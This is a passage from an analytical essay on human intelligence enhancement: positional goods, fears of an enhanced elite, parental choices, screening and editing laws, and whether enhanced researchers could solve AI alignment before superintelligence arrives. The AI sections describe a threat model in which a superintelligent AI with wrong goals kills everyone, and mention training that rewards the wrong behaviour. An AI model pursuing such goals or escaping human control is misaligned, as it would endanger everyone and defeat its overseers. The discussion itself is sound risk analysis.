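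Norms can pressure people even more than employers do. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of literacy, which changes how the brain processes language. Governments make children learn to read, and adults who cannot read miss out on much of modern life, yet few people object to this pressure. Bostrom and Sandberg expect that as enhancements become accepted and affordable, society may likewise become less willing to support people who refuse them. The comparison is limited because learning to read injures nobody, while similar pressure to have an implant would push people into brain surgery.

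### Positional goods

A positional good is one whose value depends on other people not having it. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good candidates for a job worth 10 points to whoever gets it. The expense, time and side effects of enhancement take away 2 points from each person who enhances. If only one of them enhances, that person gets the job. If both or neither do, each has an even chance. The last column also includes discoveries, on the assumption that each enhanced person makes discoveries worth 3 points to Ana and 3 to Ben.

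| Who enhances | Job only (Ana, Ben) | Job and discoveries (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Only Ana | 8, 0 | 11, 3 |
| Only Ben | 0, 8 | 3, 11 |
| Both | 3, 3 | 9, 9 |

When only the job is at stake, Ana does better by enhancing whether or not Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. Both therefore enhance. Each then has the same even chance of getting the job as before but has also borne the cost of enhancing, so both would have been better off if neither could enhance.

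With discoveries included, Ana and Ben get 9 points each if both enhance, compared with 5 if neither does. Both would still be better off than if neither enhanced as long as each person's discoveries were worth more than 1 point to each of them. But if Ben refuses while Ana enhances, he gets only 3 points. Her discoveries would have to be worth 5 points to him for him to do as well as he did when nobody enhanced. Enhancement can therefore benefit society as a whole and still hurt those who decline it.

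People can also enhance themselves too little. Suppose no job is at stake and each person's enhancement leads to discoveries worth 1.5 points to each of them. Neither would give up 2 points to gain 1.5, although each would be 1 point better off if both did. A government would then have a reason to subsidize enhancement.

Most abilities are valuable partly in themselves and partly as an advantage over other people. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that a good memory is worth having even if everyone has one, and that smarter people could solve problems for everyone else. They also cite a study that linked each additional IQ point to 2.1 percent more income for men and 3.6 percent more for women. At those rates, a 5-point gain would correspond to about 11 percent more income for men and 19 percent more for women. If the extra pay came entirely from getting jobs ahead of other people, giving everyone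 5 points would not raise anyone's income, but the study's figures do not show how much comes from that and how much from doing better work.

### Enhancements that go out of date

Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, argues that constant improvement in enhancements would make the race worse. People could not update many of the most powerful ones. Parents choose an embryo only once, some implants may work only if put in while a child's brain is still adaptable, and surgery on adults can leave scars that rule out a better device later. People now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years at their peak relative to others. In what Sparrow calls an "enhanced rat race", this could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, before younger people with better enhancements overtook them.

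Even people who wanted an enhancement for its own sake, such as a better memory to enjoy books, would have to compete for work with people who had better enhancements. Parents would have the hardest decision, because waiting would get their child a better enhancement but waiting too long would get the child none. Sparrow concludes that each family could have good reason to enhance even though all of them would prefer that nobody could, and that society might reasonably ban enhancements that people cannot update.

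His argument depends on enhancements improving about as fast as consumer electronics, and he accepts that people might tolerate falling behind over three or four decades. Embryo selection has improved much more slowly. Between 2019 and 2026, better polygenic scores added only about 4 IQ points to the average gain from choosing among ten embryos. The Flynn effect produced a gap of about 6 points between people born 20 years apart without making the older ones unemployable. But if iterated selection worked and each year's children scored even one point higher than the previous year's, that gap would be 20 points, and a ban would be easier to justify.

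### The fear of an elite

One of Vinge's informal reviewers, worried about amplifying individuals, warned of a "rather sinister elite". Vinge thought evolution had taught people to see competition as deadly, although today losers can often copy the winners' methods and join them. A genetic advantage is harder to copy. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot buy.

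Fekete worries that advantage could compound, with wealthy people buying enhancements, earning more as a result, and gaining influence over who could enhance next. If each generation of enhancement raised a family's earnings by 10 percent, then after five generations a family that always had access would earn about 61 percent more than one that never had it. If the second family got each improvement one generation late, the gap would stay at 10 percent, so a temporary head start is much less dangerous than the power to keep others out.

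*HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on the possible harms of human intelligence amplification, suggests that the first large cohort of enhanced people might form a close community and do damage without meaning to. Its members could make the same mistakes, fail to correct one another, and persuade an overly trusting society to let them take risks.

The usual reply to worries about inequality is that enhancements will get cheaper. Bostrom and Sandberg say much depends on whether enhancement is expensive, like good schools, or cheap, like caffeine. They add that it may be easier to enhance people with low ability than those near their biological best, which would narrow the gap in talent. Sparrow answers that the price of a given feature falls while the latest version stays expensive. For embryo selection, the larger obstacle is IVF, which requires doctors, laboratories and minor surgery and won't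 become cheap just because DNA sequencing does.

Governments could provide enhancements free of charge. The *Hankyoreh* column recommends this for brain implants. Doing the same for embryo selection in the United States might cost roughly $94 billion a year, assuming about 3.6 million births that each require one $20,000 IVF cycle and a $6,000 test. That is about a tenth of what the country spends on public schools, and a government could afford it if the benefit were large. But millions of women who could conceive without help would have to take hormone injections and have their eggs extracted, and many would refuse even if it were free. Sparrow's objection also applies, because children born under the program would still fall behind those born later.

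*HIA and X-risk part 2* treats open access as an ethical requirement. It allows for an expensive period of early development but holds that whoever develops a strong method has a heavy moral duty to share it. It also argues on political grounds that restricting access would cause justified conflict. But open access would not make enhancement voluntary. If everyone could afford it, refusing could become an even greater disadvantage, as being unable to read did when literacy spread.

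### Could enhanced people count for more?

Members of an elite might claim that their interests matter more than other people's. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that this could be true of radically enhanced people, whom he calls post-persons, and that it would therefore be wrong to risk creating them.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan objects that being a person is a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do and hold others accountable has full moral status, and reasoning better adds nothing to it, so a genius does not outrank anyone else. Agar replies that there may be another threshold higher up. Humans might be like students in an intermediate Spanish class, whose levels vary quite a bit but who move to the advanced class if they improve enough.

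Agar admits that he cannot describe the higher threshold. He thinks this is to be expected, because anyone who really understood the reasoning that made someone a post-person could do that reasoning, and so would be one. As evidence that such a threshold exists, he points out that rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and people have more, and argues that it would be surprising if the series stopped with people.

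He assumes that post-persons would always act rightly, which makes his conclusion more disturbing. Most people accept lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for serious human diseases, and nobody would treat a monkey for Parkinson's disease ahead of a human patient. Post-persons might be justified in treating ordinary people the same way. Their victims could complain only about the earlier decision to create post-persons.

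Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but does not accept that creating them would be wrong. Monkeys are badly off partly because people mistreat them, so their situation is a poor guide to how people would fare among beings who never mistreat anyone. Even if ordinary people did lose, the richness of the post-persons' lives might outweigh the loss. Douglas imagines a world with animals but no people. Adding people would make the animals' lives worse, but it isn't clear that this would be wrong.

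Agar's pattern is weak evidence because each step added a new capacity. Sheep can suffer, unlike rocks, and people can hold one another responsible, unlike sheep. More intelligence does not obviously add a comparable capacity. Strong amplification from an IQ of 100 to 150 would also stay within the human range, where Agar accepts that differences in ability may not affect moral status.

A more immediate danger is that enhanced people would believe they ranked higher, whether or not they did. Vinge recalls that Good proposed treating your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. Vinge admired this rule but found it hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. Sparrow's rat race suggests an answer. If every enhanced group expected a more capable one within a few years, each would have a selfish reason to establish the custom of treating the less capable well.

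### Choices made for children

The most powerful genetic methods work before birth, so parents would choose them for someone who cannot consent. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that a designed child could not see herself as the sole author of her life. A teenager can dispute and reject the way her parents raised her, but not a gene they chose. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can assume the child would agree.

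Bostrom and Sandberg report the reply that a child is no freer if chance determines her genes than if her parents do. This is true, but parents who choose her genes may also have plans for her. A girl whose parents chose her genes for musical talent may feel that she is failing them if she stops playing. This objection applies better to gene editing than to embryo selection, because if her parents had not selected her embryo, they would have had a different child instead of her.

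The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should not close off choices children ought to be able to make later. Fekete gives the example of parents who make a child unusually compliant, which may suit the parents better than the child. Making a child into one of Yudkowsky's "Specialists", who have one skill strengthened at the expense of others, would clearly violate this right. A general gain in intelligence would probably open more choices than it closed.

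Under Julian Savulescu's more demanding principle of procreative beneficence (2001), parents should select, of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life, at least when doing so wouldn't burden them much. The table applies all three ideas to familiar and proposed choices.

| Choice | Habermas | Open future | Procreative beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Allows it, since a child can later reject what she was taught | Requires a broad education | Does not apply, because the child already exists |
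| Screening embryos for a fatal childhood disease | Can allow it, on the assumption that the child would agree | Supports choosing a child who will live to make her own choices | Requires it if the cost is low |
| Selecting embryos for intelligence | Objects to parents imposing a plan | Allows a general gain, but not one that narrows other abilities | Requires it if it improves the child's expected life |

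An objection to all shaping of children would rule out schooling, and an objection to all selection would rule out disease screening. Selecting for intelligence is harder to justify because the benefit to the child is less certain. Bostrom and Sandberg cite studies that found no link between intelligence and happiness, although more intelligent people tend to be healthier and earn more. Some of the extra income depends on being more intelligent than other people, so if every parent followed Savulescu's principle, part of the advantage would cancel out. A couple already using IVF has a modest reason to select for intelligence, but a couple who can conceive naturally would have to go through IVF first, which is a substantial burden.

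Fekete thinks that if an enhancement were safe, reliable and widely available, parents could one day have a duty to provide it to their children, and that society might enforce that duty as it enforces schooling. No current method meets those conditions.

Critics such as the bioethicist Leon Kass fear that parents will come to see children as products. Bostrom and Sandberg reply that there is no clear evidence for this, and that similar predictions about IVF proved wrong. But ordinary IVF doesn't promise parents a particular kind of child, whereas a company that sells IQ predictions gives them a number their child may fall short of. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) accuses embryo-screening startups such as Herasight of pressuring parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

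In *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'*, Ball (2026) calls one such service eugenics. Defenders of "liberal eugenics", including Agar in a 2004 book, argue that the eugenics programs of the last century were coercive, whereas here parents choose for themselves. That difference is important, but it becomes smaller if parents choose mainly because they fear their child will be left behind.

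### What the public accepts

Many people seem willing to select embryos for more than health. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reports on research in which 61 percent of people were willing to screen embryos for nonmedical traits. People favored screening for disease over traits such as intelligence when the question was abstract, but most of that difference disappeared when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos. They avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

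The choice was hypothetical, and the embryos in it already existed, so nobody had to decide whether to go through IVF. Avoiding a low IQ may also feel more like preventing a disability than seeking an advantage. People were much less accepting of gene editing for intelligence in a 2018 Pew Research Center survey. Only 19 percent of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to make the baby more intelligent, while 72 percent thought it appropriate to treat a serious disease this way.

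### The law on screening and editing

Most laws distinguish between choosing an embryo and changing one. Porneso notes that medical professionals in most European countries offer prenatal screening for extra chromosomes and rare single-gene diseases. The rules for choosing among embryos vary more.

| Country | Screening embryos | Editing embryos to start a pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal limit on the traits parents may select | Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials |
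| United Kingdom | Mainly for serious inherited conditions, so clinics may not rank embryos by IQ | Illegal |
| Germany | Only for a high risk of serious inherited disease or stillbirth, with an ethics committee's approval | Illegal |
| Japan | Professional guidelines restrict it to serious conditions | A 2026 law aims to prevent it |

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. On July 17, 2026, Japan's parliament passed a law to regulate gene-edited babies. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026), the law is meant to stop parents from altering a child's appearance and other characteristics to suit their preferences.

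Elsewhere, heritable genome editing is under debate again. South Africa's health research ethics council included a section on it in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, legal scholars, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 began a wider consultation. In the United States, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York startup that hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

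A national ban may do more to change who gets a service than to stop people from getting it. British couples have obtained their embryos' genetic data from clinics and paid American companies to rank the embryos. This takes money and knowledge, so a ban can increase inequality even if it was meant partly to prevent it.

Governments may also fear falling behind one another. Vinge argued that banning an advance in automation that gives a competitive advantage merely ensures that someone else gets it first. However, eight years after He's announcement, no government is known to be racing to produce children with heritable edits, perhaps because any advantage would be uncertain and about two decades away. A treatment that quickly made adults much more capable would be far harder for a government to renounce alone.

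## Would enhanced people make superintelligence safer?

Some of the strongest supporters of human enhancement want it mainly as a defense against AI. They fear that a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals would kill everyone, and they doubt that researchers of today's ability can build one with the right goals, a task known as the alignment problem. More intelligent people might solve it or find another way out. The argument has four premises:

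1. Enhanced people will be ready to work before anyone builds a superintelligence.
2. They will have humane values.
3. Their work will help safety more than it speeds up dangerous AI.
4. Society will listen to them.

If enhanced people arrive too late to help, their supporters will have wasted some money and effort, though the children might still be healthier. But if enhanced people have bad values or mostly speed up AI, the world will be in more danger than it would have been without them.

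### Who makes the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed Algernon's law, and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that the alignment problem is solvable but that researchers cannot yet tell a real solution from one that only feels right. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who were often sure they were about to make gold, but warn that a mistake about superintelligence, unlike an alchemist's, might kill everyone. They also reject having AI solve the problem, because an AI able to do so would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer.

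Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful about people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, which shows that a human mind can sometimes get a hard problem right by thinking. Enhanced researchers might do this more reliably and notice when they were fooling themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect enhanced researchers to compete with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they compare trying to keep pace this way to building cyborg horses with 1908 technology to race the Model T.

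TsviBT is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent seven years at MIRI and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, according to the podcast episode *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025). The project promotes reprogenetics, the use of biotechnology to let parents make genetic choices for their future children. He has a stake in the argument, since *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* gives the danger from AI as one reason to donate. He wants many people with intelligence 7 standard deviations above the mean because he thinks a good outcome depends on solving philosophical problems that nobody alive could solve in the few decades available (*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*).

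Bostrom holds a weaker version of the argument, that more capable people would on balance manage the arrival of superintelligence better. This could be true even if people of ordinary ability can solve alignment.

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, held a grant round on human self-enhancement. *SFF's HSEE grant round* lists brain interfaces and gene editing in the brain among its suggested projects.

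### Would enhanced people arrive in time?

The most promising genetic methods work before birth. TsviBT expects a delay of at least 15 or 20 years while the children grow up, and a commenter on his post *New cause area* (2026) estimates that it would take 20 to 25 years for them to become active researchers.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

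If the trend continued, models' time horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in late 2028 and 80,000 hours, a 40-year career, in the spring of 2030, when a child conceived today would be two years old. Fifteen years of doubling would produce a horizon longer than the combined careers of everyone who has ever lived, so the trend must stop or become meaningless long before the child grows up. Nobody knows when that will happen, but unless it happens very soon, 20 years will seem a long time to wait.

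These dates do not depend much on the details of METR's method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

How well progress on software predicts progress on other work is less clear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research probably needs more of this kind of judgment than coding does. That makes it more likely that people will still have something to contribute in 20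 years, but also that AI will become very powerful before anyone can make it safe.

AI is also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

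### Long timelines, a pause and faster methods

TsviBT concedes in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* that reprogenetics will be almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, arrives within 15 years, but he doubts anyone should be confident that it will. He thinks today's models got most of their abilities by copying what people had already worked out, and are still well behind people at learning from few examples and forming good new concepts. He also expects AI to do little for the most important research, because coding is not what holds that research back. METR's estimate for Anthropic weakens this last point, because it suggests that AI assistance has sped up progress as a whole.

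He also argues that enhancement could be worth pursuing even if AGI will probably come soon. Suppose there is a fixed chance *h* each year that someone builds an AGI that kills everyone. The chance of getting through *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. If extra funding let enhanced people make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, the total risk would fall by:

(1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰

The table gives the result for several values of *h*, and for a faster program that would make the world safe in 20 years instead of 30.

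| Chance of AGI each year | Median wait for AGI | Risk removed, 40 years instead of 50 | Risk removed, 20 years instead of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 34 years | 8.2 points | 12.2 points |
| 5 percent | 14 years | 5.2 points | 14.4 points |
| 10 percent | 7 years | 1.0 point | 7.9 points |
| 20 percent | 3 years | 0.01 points | 1.0 point |

A benefit of one percentage point is large when the whole world's population is at risk, because it would save about 80 million lives on average. But the calculation assumes that enhanced people would certainly succeed. If they had a one in ten chance, every figure in the table would be a tenth as large. The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. If the risk rises as AI improves, the world is unlikely to survive the decades before enhanced people are ready.

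TsviBT adds that so few people work on enhancement that one more could make an unusually large difference. He asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up enhancement. This argument is a good reason for a few people to work on enhancement, but not for society to rely on it.

A pause in AI development would help more with timing than any likely advance in genetics. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, the world has about a 7 percent chance of getting through 25 years without it. An international agreement that cut the yearly chance to 2 percent would raise this to 60 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their plan depends on such an agreement. They write that enhancement could not save anyone from a breakthrough in AI within the next few years, and that AI companies must shut down first. Enhanced researchers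 would then have years or decades to work.

TsviBT replies that a pause also needs a plan for what to do with the time. Without one, he writes, governments would be bailing out a leaking boat without patching the hull. If enhanced people are the only way out, getting them a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

The commenter on *New cause area* who gave the estimate of 20 to 25 years would instead build aligned AI first and then use it to develop safe enhancements. That would be far quicker if it worked, but it assumes that people of today's ability can solve the alignment problem, which Yudkowsky, Soares and TsviBT deny.

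Adult methods would avoid the wait for children to grow up. TsviBT says he would probably leave reprogenetics to join a project on adults if one existed on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a project, he expects adult methods to take decades too, for several reasons:

- Geneticists can learn from the billions of people already alive, but a researcher who tries a new treatment on one adult may wait a year for a single result.
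- Animals can show whether a treatment is safe, but there is no good way to measure in an animal the kind of intelligence that matters in people.
- A treated adult may need years to learn new ways of thinking, so researchers might have to wait that long to see whether a treatment had worked.
- Each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes in a brain implant may take several years of research.

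In a discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong reprogenetics technically possible within 5 or 10 years. Even if that money arrived today, the first children would reach 15 to 20 between about 2047 and 2058. A commenter there expects enhancement to take about 50 years, because researchers would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up safely before going further.

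Partly enhanced adults might still help early on. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* argues that people joined to AI could keep up with it for only a few weeks or months, so enhancement would have to help mainly by improving early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI. A modest treatment that was ready in time could therefore be more useful than a powerful one that came late.

### Would they keep humane values?

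Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned", because the most intelligent people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. A modestly enhanced person would have ordinary brain structure and emotions. An AI model learns from human writing and can sound human, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not think this gives it human motives.

Value drift is the main reason this premise might fail. A change that makes someone better at solving problems could also weaken their attachment to other people, or make them so absorbed in abstract work that they stop caring about its effects. Values might also drift without any biological side effect, since a person who understands things that nobody else does may come to find other people's concerns trivial.

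The danger probably depends on the enhancement method. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* rates value drift as much more likely in brain emulation than in other methods. Some of the brain's slow processes are essential to what people value in thinking, but most emulation researchers are not working on them. A software copy could therefore reason well and still have distorted or alien values. The table compares emulations with enhanced people and AI models.

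| | Enhanced person | Brain emulation | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A living human brain | A software copy of one | A network trained on human writing and on tasks |
| How values could go wrong | Side effects of genes or treatments | Missing or distorted parts of the copy | Training that rewards the wrong behavior |
| How quickly a fault could spread | Over years, person by person | As fast as computers can run new copies | As fast as computers can run new copies |
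| Experience with similar minds | Thousands of years, near the normal range | None | A few years |

Enhanced people have a clear advantage in the last two rows. A bad person with an IQ of 200 would be a serious problem, but nobody could quickly make a million copies of them. The advantage would be smaller if every clinic used the same polygenic score and that score had an unnoticed effect on character, because thousands of children might share the same fault.

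Vinge thought a being built from scratch might turn out more benign than an enhanced human, who would have "a kernel based on fang and talon". But evolution gave people loyalty and affection as well as aggression, and an enhanced person would keep all of these. An artificial mind might have no evolved hunger for status or revenge, but it also might not care about anyone. Vinge's worry is therefore a good reason to limit the power of any one enhanced person, but weak evidence that an AI model would be kinder.

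Yudkowsky and Soares take the danger of a power grab seriously. They would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly, and have them work in an institution with well-designed incentives. These conditions suit adult volunteers better than children, since nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic.

The premise that highly intelligent people have ordinary motives is also weaker for stronger enhancements, because the evidence for it comes from people who have lived, and nobody has lived with intelligence 7 standard deviations above the mean. The values of the people most likely to solve the alignment problem would therefore be the hardest to predict. *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that society might also find it harder to teach such people its values, understand what they were doing, or notice when they were mistaken or lying.

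### Moral enhancement first?

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement would be dangerous without moral enhancement. They reasoned that it is easier to do harm than good, and that scientific progress gives more people the means to kill on a huge scale. Human morality evolved for life in small groups, so people care much more about family and friends than about strangers or future generations. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science without correcting this. Persson and Savulescu therefore wanted research on ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and thought everyone might have to use them if they proved safe.

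A rough calculation shows why they considered compulsion. Suppose one person in a million would destroy humanity if they could, and one in 100,000 is clever enough to do it. If the two traits are unrelated, a world of 8 billion people contains on average 0.08 people with both. If enhancement makes ten times as many people clever enough, the number rises to 0.8. To bring it back to 0.08, moral enhancement would have to reform nine-tenths of the would-be destroyers, who are the people least likely to volunteer for it.

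The bioethicist John Harris replied that people are not really good unless they are free to do wrong. He also argued that much wrongdoing comes from prejudice and false beliefs, which better reasoning can correct, so cognitive enhancement may improve morals. His second argument applies better to racism than to greed, since a greedy person may already understand the harm. The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton pointed out that a safe moral enhancement would also need great scientific advances. If people had to wait for it before enhancing their thinking, they might never get either enhancement.

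Moral enhancement also has no good candidate treatment. Its supporters once had hopes for oxytocin, a hormone involved in trust and bonding, but in 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that it made people favor their own group. Such favoritism could worsen an arms race between countries.

The commenter on *New cause area* who would build aligned AI first also suggests a milder policy, in which a charity would pay for people's cognitive enhancement only if they also accepted moral enhancement. The commenter admits that someone would have to define moral improvement. Rich people could avoid the condition by paying for their own cognitive enhancement.

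TsviBT thinks wisdom and sanity are probably harder to increase than intelligence, so he hopes instead that enough people will be enhanced for some to have these qualities by chance. If one person in a thousand has the necessary character, a million enhanced people would include about a thousand who have it. But the other 999,000 would be just as intelligent, and many of them might work on AI.

### Would their work help safety more than danger?

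TsviBT has written an essay on each side of this question. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), about human intelligence amplification and existential risk, he argues that a good outcome takes more ideas to achieve than a bad one, so more brainpower should help good projects more than bad ones. For example, anyone can cut a patient with a knife, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next, and it is harder to get useful power from nuclear material than to pile it up until it melts down.

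Persson and Savulescu started from the same fact and drew the opposite conclusion. Which conclusion is right depends on what currently prevents the harm. If people already know how to cause it, more intelligence mostly helps those trying to prevent it, but if it still requires a difficult discovery, more intelligence also brings that discovery closer. AGI may require such a discovery, since TsviBT himself doubts that researchers have all the ideas they need to build it.

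His other main argument is that alignment allows only one attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive a failed superintelligence to learn from it. Researchers would have to get alignment right through hard theoretical work, which depends heavily on intelligence, whereas AI developers can keep trying until something works. Enhancement might also reduce the motive to build AGI, because millions of brilliant people could supply the cures and inventions that its builders promise. TsviBT suspects this effect would be small, since many developers want money or status.

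*HIA and X-risk part 2*, from January 2026, gives the case against, though TsviBT does not believe every argument in it. He divides AI research into "Red" work, which applies proven ideas in huge training runs, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas. Governments can detect the data centers that Red work needs, but Blue researchers may need only ordinary computers and conversation, so their work is much harder to find or even define. Blue work would also gain the most from enhanced minds because it depends most on difficult ideas.

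Enhancement may help alignment research less than it helps AI development. According to the essay, AI developers can test many ideas on working systems, combine the ones that succeed, and divide the work among large teams. Alignment researchers cannot experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist, and each must understand a long list of failed approaches before making progress. The work also takes patience and humility, which a higher IQ does not provide. Alignment would therefore mainly need a few extraordinary people, and a modest increase in the intelligence of many people would help AI developers more.

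If enhanced people sped up AI and alignment research equally, the order in which the two finish would not change. Suppose AGI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 30 years away. Doubling the speed of both would bring AGI in 10 years and the solution in 15. For the solution to arrive first, alignment research would need a speedup more than 1.5 times that of AI research. Doubling both would still shrink the gap from 10 years to 5, so a pause in AI development would need to last only half as long. Enhancement is therefore much more useful if governments can hold AI back just before it reaches AGI.

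The prospect of enhanced people might also speed up AI development. AI companies might rush to finish before enhanced people could replace or restrain them, and a country whose rival did not share its enhancement program might turn to AGI to avoid falling behind. Announcing an enhancement program could start this race two decades before the enhanced children were able to help.

Some enhancement methods would also help AI developers directly. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a partial understanding of how the brain stores thoughts could give AI researchers ideas before biologists had finished using it. A partly successful brain emulation could be a major step toward AGI. Polygenic scores and stem cells reveal much less about how to build a mind, so genetic methods look safer than brain interfaces in this respect.

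The best available evidence is what highly intelligent people do now. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimates that several million people have an IQ above 145 and says that almost none of them are working to reduce the danger from AI. The commenter suspects that intelligence has little to do with recognizing which problems matter most. TsviBT tentatively answers that such judgment takes both intelligence and other rare traits, and that more intelligence is a poor substitute for the missing traits. If so, raising intelligence alone would mostly produce more highly intelligent people who don't work on reducing the danger.

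*HIA and X-risk part 1* replies to this kind of objection that if society directs its cleverest people into dangerous work, that is itself a hard problem that will take more brainpower to solve. But people intelligent enough to fix a bad system of incentives could still prefer to profit from it.

### Would society listen?

TsviBT expects enhanced people to be persuasive partly because their ability would be obvious. AI developers can now dismiss critics who know less about the technology than they do, but that would be harder if many people who were plainly more intelligent and better informed said that nobody should build AGI. He also expects more intelligent developers to take the danger more seriously. Someone who understands how viruses spread immediately fears a used needle, even though the virus is invisible, and someone who understood AI well enough might fear a training run in the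 same way.

Recent history is discouraging. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the three companies kept building more capable models. Their leaders seem to have continued more because they expected competitors to go ahead without them than because they failed to see the danger. Greater intelligence does not change that expectation.

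Laws could change this, but *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that enhancement would help regulation the least, because regulation depends mostly on explaining the danger, getting lawmakers' attention and giving people time to think, and most of the people involved would be unenhanced adults. If AI research speeds up and lawmaking does not, developers may escape regulation, as film pirates often have.

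Enhancement could also make it harder for society to act together. Countries might quarrel over it when they should be negotiating about AI. Unenhanced people might conclude they no longer had a say in the future and stop trying to influence it. A government that ignored international pressure against enhancement might ignore limits on AI too.

TsviBT's remedy is open access to enhancement. He argues that if nearly everyone can become more capable, the majority who do not want AGI will also become better at restraining the minority who do. This would protect against a small elite, but it could take generations because most adults would not benefit from a genetic method.

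Too much deference to enhanced people could be as dangerous as too little, since a trusting public might let the first large group of them build AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers would know the limits of their own knowledge. Outsiders would need some way to check this before trusting the researchers with an irreversible decision, such as asking them for predictions that ordinary people could test.

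### The reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to detect bias toward the status quo. If someone says that raising human intelligence would be bad, Bostrom and Ord would ask whether lowering it would be bad too. Anyone who answers yes is claiming that the present level is about the best possible, and ought to explain why. If they can't, they may be biased toward the status quo.

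TsviBT argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk from AI, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest, so raising it would probably reduce the risk. He acknowledges that this is not really a proof.

Bostrom and Ord added a second version, the double reversal test. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and people prevent this with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, so everyone becomes more intelligent than before. If nobody would then want to undo the treatment, it is hard to see why the same increase would be wrong today.

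Removing lead from gasoline is a partial real-world example of cognitive enhancement. It probably raised the intelligence of millions of children, and hardly anyone would put the lead back to slow down AI. But lead also damages health in other ways, and removing it did not raise anyone's intelligence beyond the normal human range, so support for removing lead does not show that strong amplification is safe.

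Someone who thinks AGI is by far the greatest danger could consistently answer the test by saying that humanity would be safer if it were less intelligent, because people of much lower ability could not build AGI. They would not have to recommend making anyone less intelligent, which would be a terrible wrong and would leave people less able to deal with every other danger.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives another answer, which is that the present level has an advantage because laws, schools and habits of trust have adapted to people as they are. A sudden change could break them. This objection applies much more to rapid change than to slow change.

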